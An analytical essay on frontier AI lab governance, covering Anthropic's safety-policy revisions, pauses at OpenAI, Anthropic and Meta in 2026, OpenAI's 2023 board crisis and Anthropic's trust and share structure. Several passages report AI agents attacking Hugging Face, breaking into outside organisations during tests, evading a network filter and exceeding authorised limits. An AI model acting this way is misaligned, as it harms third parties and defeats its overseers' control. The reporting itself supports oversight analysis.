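Anthropic (2026) said its tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Companies will struggle to persuade others to stop if they can't tell whether they have crossed their own thresholds.

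Anthropic had also expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, but the US government had focused on competitiveness instead. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it argued that rewriting the policy openly was better. That is a fair point, since outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition harder to notice.

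Anthropic mainly made the usual argument against pausing alone, that less careful rivals would set the pace. It added that a developer that paused would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. In the same passage, it conceded that this "has not yet arisen."

Critics can reply that Anthropic expected competition. In 2023 it refused to count rivals' models as part of the background risk, citing the danger of a race to the bottom. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had also already warned, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose two labs take turns releasing models, and each releases a model only if it judges it no riskier than the other's last one. If each model is actually 10% riskier than its lab judges, the true risk after ten releases is 1.1¹⁰, or about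 2.6, times the starting level, even though every release met the standard.

Defenders of the change can point out that the old promise was never absolute. The board could always revise it, and the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The policy also did some good. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the independent research organisation GovAI, credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

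Still, Anthropic would not have made the change if keeping the old rule had carried no disadvantage. By its own account, a "collective action problem" drove the change, meaning that it feared being the only company to pause. It gave up the promise in advance, without anyone having to demand it, so nobody will know whether it would have paused alone.

Anthropic replaced hard commitments partly with public goals that it grades itself on, and it has kept at least one of them. It promised to build an internal method that would defeat its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try, and it finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This took research effort but didn't require turning away sales or falling behind a rival, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when safety and revenue conflict.

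### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework takes the opposite starting point to Anthropic's. OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default but may lower them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

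Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a looser clause. The company recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and noted that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The clause can apply even if no rival releases anything dangerous, and DeepMind didn't promise to announce any use of it.

On paper, OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three, because it requires a specific event and a public admission. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a change it wanted to make "doesn't meaningfully" add to the risk. Under its framework, the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the final decision after advice from an internal safety group, and the board can reverse it. At Google DeepMind, councils of senior staff approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold.

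Vague wording is common in AI companies' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mostly from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. The scoring involved judgement and was done before Anthropic rewrote its framework. It also covered documents, not behaviour, so a company with a poor framework might still act well under pressure, but outsiders couldn't have predicted that from what it published.

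### The pauses of 2026

Several of the labs did hold something back in 2026, and their choices are better evidence than their frameworks.

| Company | What it held back | Dates and length | Trigger | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement-learning training aimed at products | Two weeks; announced 18 August | Attack on Hugging Face | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold until 28 August | Attack on Hugging Face | Yes |
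| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks; announced 31 August | Apparently, break-ins by Claude models during tests | Unclear |
| Meta | A Muse model | Length unclear; Zuckerberg cited it on 15 September | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | From late September; no fixed end | An agent that evaded network controls | Apparently not by early October |
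| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; shelved by 28 September | Poor results in internal tests | Not by early October |
| Anthropic | Its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei | No |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This makes agents more capable, but it also gives them practice at getting round obstacles. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which had disclosed the attack four days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the two-week pause, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the longer hold on the company's largest run.

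OpenAI's September pause was broader. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming, but said it first had to be confident that it had additional safeguards.

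Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improvement rather than its whole product.

Anthropic described its summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier it had disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. Meta's delay is the hardest to assess, because Zuckerberg cited it to argue against a joint slowdown, which gave him a reason to make it sound significant.

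It is mostly unclear who made these decisions. If OpenAI followed its framework, Altman or someone he had chosen made the final decision on its pauses. Zuckerberg spoke for Meta about its delay, and Amodei announced Anthropic's November delay in an essay under his own name.

### Before the harm or after it

OpenAI's August pauses followed an attack that was already public, and Anthropic's summer measures came after it had disclosed its own break-ins in July. The September pause followed another escape. These were responsible reactions, but by then continuing as before could also hurt the companies, through investigations, lawsuits and the loss of customers who feared being attacked next. After an incident, the people who want to continue have to explain why it won't happen again, which reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced.

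OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because the company acted on a test result before the public could use the model. But it did so in the same fortnight as the September escape. A model that exceeded its authorised limits would have alarmed the company less a year earlier, so we can't conclude from this case that tests alone would have stopped a release.

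Anthropic's November delay looks most like a choice made in advance. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to make the model safer and its weights harder to steal (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It said it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also stopped general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei acknowledged "costly delays."

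Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had caused it. Rumours spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, but the company didn't confirm them and some experts dismissed them. Anthropic was also under pressure from critics to slow down, which makes a delay easier to choose than when only engineers know it is needed. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that it was not a safe lab. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

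The delay doesn't count as holding the line in the sense used here, because Anthropic wasn't defending a limit it had stated in advance. Anthropic had promised to delay in two situations, but both require strong evidence about its rivals, and Amodei didn't present the delay as a case of either. The delay fits better with a sentence Anthropic had added to its policy by July, where it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. Anthropic also went further than its October prospectus, which thezvi took to rule out slowing down alone, because a month later it did slow down alone, at least for six weeks.

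Anthropic's written promises were a poor guide to its conduct. In 2023 it promised more than it was later willing to guarantee, and in 2026 it went further than its commitments required. An outsider who wants to know whether Anthropic will pause next time has to assess Amodei and the people around him, because its written commitments mostly leave the choice to them.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop." Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances have left it no choice. Anthropic's record in 2026 fits Mowshowitz's description better than Amodei's.

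Anthropic also plans a weaker safeguard for itself than Amodei wants the law to require of labs. He wants a mandatory waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try out a wait of 14 days. This is consistent with his view that a company can't go far alone, and suggests he thinks a company acting alone can manage roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait he considers necessary.

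### What waiting costs

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company was worth $2 trillion at one point on the first day and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, a gain of around $90 billion at the $1.3 trillion valuation, which suggests that investors did not hate the delay.

The rise makes it harder to describe the delay as a sacrifice, at least so far, but it doesn't show that caution is profitable. Investors may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, welcomed the sign that security was improving, or reacted to the rumours about encryption. They could respond very differently to a six-month delay, especially if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

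The larger cost would be lost growth. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, which thezvi considered disappointing after the growth earlier in the year. Suppose the company's growth stopped completely for six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter and then resumed at the same pace. Without the interruption, revenue would have grown by a factor of

1.45^(6/13) ≈ 1.19

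in those six weeks, so from then on it would be about 16% lower than it would otherwise have been. At the third quarter's level, that is about $2.7 billion a quarter. The true cost should be much smaller, because Anthropic can keep winning customers with the models it already sells. But its adjusted operating margin was only 11%, so a shortfall of 16% would more than wipe out its profit if it had already committed itself to the costs of a larger business.

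*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts the computing commitments in Anthropic's prospectus at $417 billion, while thezvi puts them at roughly $800 billion. The lower figure covers future leases of computing equipment and infrastructure, and the higher one covers computing commitments of every kind. A lease gives a company control of particular buildings or machines for a period. If a company instead promises to buy computing from a cloud provider that chooses which machines to use, accountants generally record a purchase commitment rather than a lease. Such purchases probably explain most of the gap of about $380 billion.

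The $417 billion is a little over three times the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand. At the third quarter's rate, it equals about six years of revenue, and the $800 billion equals almost twelve. Neither total is due all at once, but the payments come due whether or not a new model is ready, and investors bought the shares expecting revenue to grow fast enough to cover the payments.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford to pause, but that promise doesn't appear among the governance measures in version 3.0. The company can still afford a pause of a few months. Its adjusted operating costs in the third quarter were about $15 billion, and its cash would have covered more than two years of costs at that level, even with no revenue.

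A longer pause would be much harder, because computing bills are set to grow and a model that falls behind its rivals earns less to pay them. The commitments also make each successive decision harder. In January, Anthropic will review its delay. To extend it, the company would have to leave expensive computing capacity idle or find other work for it, and explain to new shareholders why six weeks wasn't enough.

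## Can a board hold a chief executive to the company's mission?

If Amodei decides in January to end Anthropic's delay, the company's directors could overrule him. OpenAI's directors had similar authority over Sam Altman and used it to dismiss him in November 2023. Five days later he was reinstated, and most of the directors lost their seats. The episode is still the best test of whether a board can control the chief executive of a frontier AI company.

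### A charity with investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. It soon needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 the directors moved its work into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), Microsoft eventually owned 49% of the subsidiary and committed up to $13 billion.

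The nonprofit's directors had unusually broad legal freedom to put its mission before profit. They kept full control of the subsidiary, and their duty was to build safe artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, for the benefit of all humanity. The company capped investors' profits and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation." Investors couldn't vote the directors out, and the directors apparently owned few shares, if any.

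### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Tasha McCauley of RAND; and Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three outsiders outnumbered Altman and Brockman four to two.

At noon on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Its public statement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board," but gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft got a few minutes' notice, and Brockman resigned the same day.

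Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but it gave 770 employees a reason to look for other jobs.

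On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Reuters reported at the time that they had also asked Amodei to run OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic, and that he had declined. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.

By Monday 20 November, 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Only three directors still supported the dismissal, and on 22 November they agreed to reinstate Altman. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with two newcomers, and the others left. The old directors won some concessions. Altman agreed to an outside investigation and didn't regain his board seat until March 2024.

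### What the directors had against him

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman hadn't warned the board before releasing ChatGPT, hadn't disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had misinformed directors about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, he lied to other directors to try to get her removed. She said the board had kept its plan secret because he would have done everything he could to stop it.

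Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. But he had relied heavily on material from Murati, and in October 2025 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He also thought the board had rushed the process and lacked experience. Former directors testified at the trial in 2026 that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

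Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection, though he apologised for not handling their conflict with more "grace and care." Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman after the crisis, pointed to the outside investigation by WilmerHale, a law firm that later represented Anthropic against the Pentagon. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

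OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. The directors had acted within their broad discretion, but his conduct "did not mandate removal." They had removed him without a full inquiry and without letting him respond. WilmerHale concluded that the board had not removed him over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

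Each side can use these findings. A board doesn't have to prove misconduct to dismiss a chief executive, and directors who can't trust what he tells them can't check whether he is following the mission. Altman's supporters can reply that the directors fired him without hearing his answer. The summary also came from a company Altman was running again, so outsiders can't judge how well the evidence supported the findings.

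The findings complicate the common description of the crisis as a fight between safety and profit. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that worries about Altman's haste to sell products contributed to his dismissal, but they concede that the directors may have had other reasons. Toner's complaint about safety processes fits both explanations because it concerns both safety and honesty.

### Why full legal authority wasn't enough

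The directors controlled the company, but its value depended on people and resources it could lose. When the crisis began, Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms without Altman, so his dismissal could have cost many employees a lot of money. Many also admired him, and the employees' letter doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

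Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat much stronger. Suppose an employee's job at OpenAI is worth V to her if most of her colleagues stay and nothing if most of them leave. Another company offers her a job worth M. If p is the probability that most of her colleagues stay, she should stay only when

pV > M, which means p > M/V

If an outside job is worth half as much to an employee as her current one, she gains by staying only if there is more than a 50% chance that her colleagues will stay too. Microsoft said it had places for everyone and would match their pay. That made the outside job worth about as much as the current one, so she had nothing to gain by staying even if she was almost sure that her colleagues would. It also meant the directors couldn't hope that staff would give up after a few weeks of looking for work. Still, signing a letter is much easier than changing employers,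 and nobody knows how many of the 700 who signed would have left.

Microsoft also supplied the computing power that OpenAI needed to train and run its models, and much of its investment came as computing credits. Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued the work with the people it hired. OpenAI would have kept its name and models but would have depended on its former staff's new employer for computing power.

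The directors might have kept some support if they had explained themselves, but they asked employees to trust them over a popular boss without giving an example of what he had done wrong. The day after the dismissal, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had not been a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. As at Thiokol, the people who wanted to stop something had to prove their case, and the directors didn't make their case in public until months later.

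A better-prepared board would have chosen a successor whom the staff trusted, spoken to Microsoft in advance and published documented examples. But these preparations would have risked secrecy, because anyone the board consulted could have warned Altman. Fried and Reiter doubt that the crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors. They may be right, but investors with that power could also have kept Altman in his job.

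Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they had once thought OpenAI's structure might let it govern itself, but had concluded that no such arrangement could reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They wanted governments to regulate AI companies.

### What two attorneys general required

OpenAI's next plan, proposed in December 2024, would have turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit owned shares but had no control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) insisted it was fully complying with its legal obligations.

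The two attorneys general accepted a revised plan in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the company, plus the right to more shares if the company reached a target valuation. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. A special class of shares gives the foundation alone the power to appoint the company's directors, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

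| Who | Powers | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's board | Appoints and removes company directors; can veto a change of mission or a sale of the company | Can choose to give up its special shares |
| Foundation's safety committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Needs to learn of a danger in time |
| Other shareholders | With two-thirds of their votes, can remove up to a third of the directors in a year | Foundation chooses the replacements |
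| Attorneys general | Receive notice of major changes; can try to enforce the terms | May lack staff or political support |

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. If OpenAI follows these terms, its overseers shouldn't again learn of a major product only after its release.

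The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) also gives the committee the right to approve the company's decisions on safety and security. The foundation must give the state at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission. OpenAI must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.

Critics disagreed about how much the attorneys general had achieved. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, called the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions "a critical foundational requirement." Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

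Weissman's objection is consistent with Eldar and Orberg's (2026) definition of nonprofit control, which requires the nonprofit to actively manage the business, not just have the right to. OpenAI's directors did try to impose their values in 2023, at least by their own account, but they failed. That failure supports Weissman's conclusion better than it supports OpenAI's.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

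After the restructuring, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Kolter. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year, until 28 October 2026, to have a second director who served only on the foundation's board. If the foundation still had eight directors then, six would sit on both boards.

Shared directors may have to judge their own decisions. A director might vote, as a member of the company's board, to prepare a new model for release, and the next day have to decide, on behalf of the foundation, whether to stop it. California addresses this with annual training to remind shared directors that their duty is to the mission. The overlap does have one advantage, because it is harder to hide information from a foundation director who attends the company's board meetings.

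The foundation's shares also give it a reason to avoid costly decisions. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in early 2026, which made a 26% stake worth about $222 billion. A safety decision that lowered the company's value by 10% would have cost the foundation about $22 billion. Fried and Reiter point out that the foundation's directors decide which causes receive its money. The directors could sincerely believe that spending $22 billion on medical research would do more good than delaying a model.

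D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was still a director after the restructuring, so Gioino's claim that Altman himself selected the current board goes too far. But all the other directors joined after the board's defeat and know what happened to their predecessors. It is unclear whether the safety committee had any part in OpenAI's 2026 pauses.

The 2025 terms give directors stronger legal backing if they confront Altman again, since the attorneys general could support them. OpenAI also now buys computing power from several companies, so Microsoft alone couldn't put as much pressure on the directors. But the attorneys general can't order researchers to stay, and rivals would be eager to hire them.

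### Musk's lawsuit and the postponed listing

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024 to enforce its original mission. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

On 18 May 2026, nine jurors unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The law allowed three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

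Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk does own a rival, xAI, and he proposed taking control of OpenAI himself in 2018 (International Business Times Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). His motives made him an awkward representative for a charity meant to benefit everyone, though they don't show that his complaint was wrong.

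The ruling shows how hard it is for a donor to hold a charity to its purpose. A charity may drift over many years, and a donor who waits until the drift is obvious can run out of time to sue. Enforcement is therefore left mainly to the two attorneys general, who may lack the will or the means to confront one of the world's most valuable companies.

The attorneys general may soon come under pressure to relax the terms of OpenAI's structure. OpenAI filed confidentially to list on the stock market in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). It later postponed its plans. On 4 November Brockman said the company would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026). Fried told Gioino that if investors disliked the structure, OpenAI might ask the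 attorneys general to change it.

### The ice-cream precedent

Most critics of mission-led boards worry that these boards will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter warn that such a board may also go too far, harming investors and producing the opposite of what it wanted. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk" after the only other company they know of where investors had no way to remove such a board.

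Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't remove them. They were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations.

The arrangement lasted about twenty years without an open break. The directors say they persuaded Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open in 2008. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The independent board had wanted this, but Unilever objected. Without the board's approval, Ben & Jerry's chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a sentence to the announcement saying the company would stay in Israel in some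 other form.

At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream, including in the territories the directors had wanted to leave. The directors sued. Unilever settled by promising to buy Palestinian almonds and give $5 million to human rights groups, but the two sides were soon back in court over how to carry out the settlement.

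In 2025 Unilever moved Ben & Jerry's into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed term limits that forced out the chair and two other Ben & Jerry's directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors challenged the changes in court.

### Does the analogy hold?

The boards of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's both took a stand that investors opposed, and both ended up further from what they wanted. At OpenAI, Altman stayed while Sutskever and other researchers concerned about safety left. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors didn't control the business, so Unilever could legally transfer the Israeli operation without them. More legal power might have helped them, but it wouldn't have helped OpenAI's directors, who already controlled the business and still couldn't make its staff stay.

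The decisions also differed. Fried and Reiter argue that the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was outside Ben & Jerry's historical mission, though its board disagreed. Deciding whether to trust the chief executive, by contrast, is part of any board's job. Danone's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2021 without causing a staff revolt.

The harm to investors is also hard to compare. Fried and Reiter put the fall in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion over a short period in 2021, but the company had published disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino puts it at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The longer the period, the less certain it is that the ice cream dispute caused the fall. For five days, OpenAI's investors were in real danger of losing everything, but by early 2026 the company was worth about ten times the $86 billion valuation at which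 employees had expected to sell their shares.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's directors made the company less safe by firing Altman. If they had kept quiet, Murati and Sutskever might have left anyway, and Altman might have faced even less scrutiny from directors who had shown they would tolerate being misled. The crisis also led to public testimony about how he ran the company, which regulators and future directors can use.

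Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two cases and that such boards might work well elsewhere. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Their argument that these boards are risky for investors is strong. They are less convincing when they attribute both failures to too much independence, because neither board was independent of the people and resources it needed to carry out its decision.

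They predict that few companies will give a board this kind of power again. Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman, and Murati, who supplied much of the evidence against him, have since founded their own AI companies. According to Gioino, neither company adopted a structure like OpenAI's.

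## What do trusts and founder voting shares protect?

Anthropic's structure, which predates OpenAI's crisis, also lets people other than investors choose directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no Anthropic shares, elects most of the board to keep the company to its mission. Before Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it added a founder voting share, which has no claim on profits but gives the seven founders a fixed 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. This share keeps the founders in charge, which protects the mission only if they want what it requires.

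### The trust's first three years

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of stock called Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan. The trustees would elect one of the company's five directors, then a second and a third as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. They would also get advance notice of certain decisions that might materially affect the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors can't vote them out.

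When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, TIME reported. He was surely right at the time, since the trust was entitled to only a minority of the board seats.

The trust was slow to appoint directors. It appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, in May 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, had given the trust's directors a majority. But Kreps stepped down 38 days later, on 22 May, as Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in an online discussion. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders.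 The trust did not yet have a majority when Amodei refused the Pentagon in February, so his refusal is not evidence that the trust works.

Critics had a more basic worry about the 2023 design, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a precaution in case its experiment went wrong, and made the required supermajority larger as the trust gained seats. Outsiders couldn't judge how strong the protection was, because the company hadn't published the trust agreement and the trust had never publicly done anything that stockholders disliked. Loops found no such stockholder power in the company's certificate and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. A second unpublished contract, the voting agreement, might even specify how the trust must choose directors.

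Trustees who never fight the founders could still influence them. The founders may consult the trustees early, or drop a plan they expect the trustees to oppose. Outsiders would see neither, so they could not distinguish these trustees from ones who agree to everything.

Judging by their backgrounds, the trustees could probably recognise a badly run company, but it is less clear whether they could tell that a particular test result should stop a launch. In July 2026 the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve who won a Nobel Prize for his work on financial crises (Anthropic, 2026). Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Other trustees include Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Before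 Stubbs joined, Kingston observed that the trust seemed well equipped to think about foreign policy and economic disruption, but less well equipped to think about losing control of AI.

### Five classes of stock

The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no founder share and left control with the trust. A later draft added it, as The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found by comparing the seven versions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the stock into five classes:

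| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | One vote per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
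| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Founders normally keep control by owning a lot of stock, but The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Amodei had only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founding chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. With one vote per share, he and his co-founders would have lost whenever the large investors united against them.

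The trust's majority on Anthropic's seven-member board depends on a seat it doesn't fully control. Boston 25 News reports that the trust elects three directors outright and the general vote elects another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Anthropic expects the founders to control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company", and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee, according to KSL.

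### Four founders out of seven

Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, and a simple majority decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore direct the whole 50.1%, even if the other three disagree. If each founder owns about 2% of Anthropic, four founders who together own about 8% can decide a shareholder vote.

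Even with his sister's vote, Dario Amodei needs two more colleagues to reach four. A single controlling founder would not need anyone else's vote, but this difference may matter little in practice because some of the seven have known one another for more than a decade.

Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless somebody abstains, but once one leaves, the other six can split three to three. The Legal 500 explains that if the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as everyone else's. The other shareholders therefore decide the outcome. If they favour a proposal by 70% to 30%, the Class F share adds about 35.1 percentage points for it and 15 against it, and the total is still 70 to 30.

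### When every outside shareholder objects

If the board delayed Anthropic's next model for a year and every outside shareholder wanted to release it now, the shareholders could not vote on the delay, because it is a business decision for the board. They could try to replace directors, but only in the three seats that the general vote fills.

They would lose even there. The Class F share supplies 50.1%, and the founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express lists holdings of between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options and other rights. If Amodei's holding is 2% of the company, the seven together have about 14%. They would cast at least that fraction of the Class A vote, since Class N doesn't vote:

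50.1% + 0.14 × 49.9% ≈ 57%

So the outsiders lose by about 57 to 43. Even if the founders sold all their ordinary shares, they would still win by 50.1 to 49.9. If the outsiders won all three seats, they would still be one short of a board majority.

Outside shareholders can't win a vote unless four founders change their minds. They can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would hurt staff and make it more expensive to raise money. They can also sue, but the safe harbour for public benefit corporations would probably protect the board.

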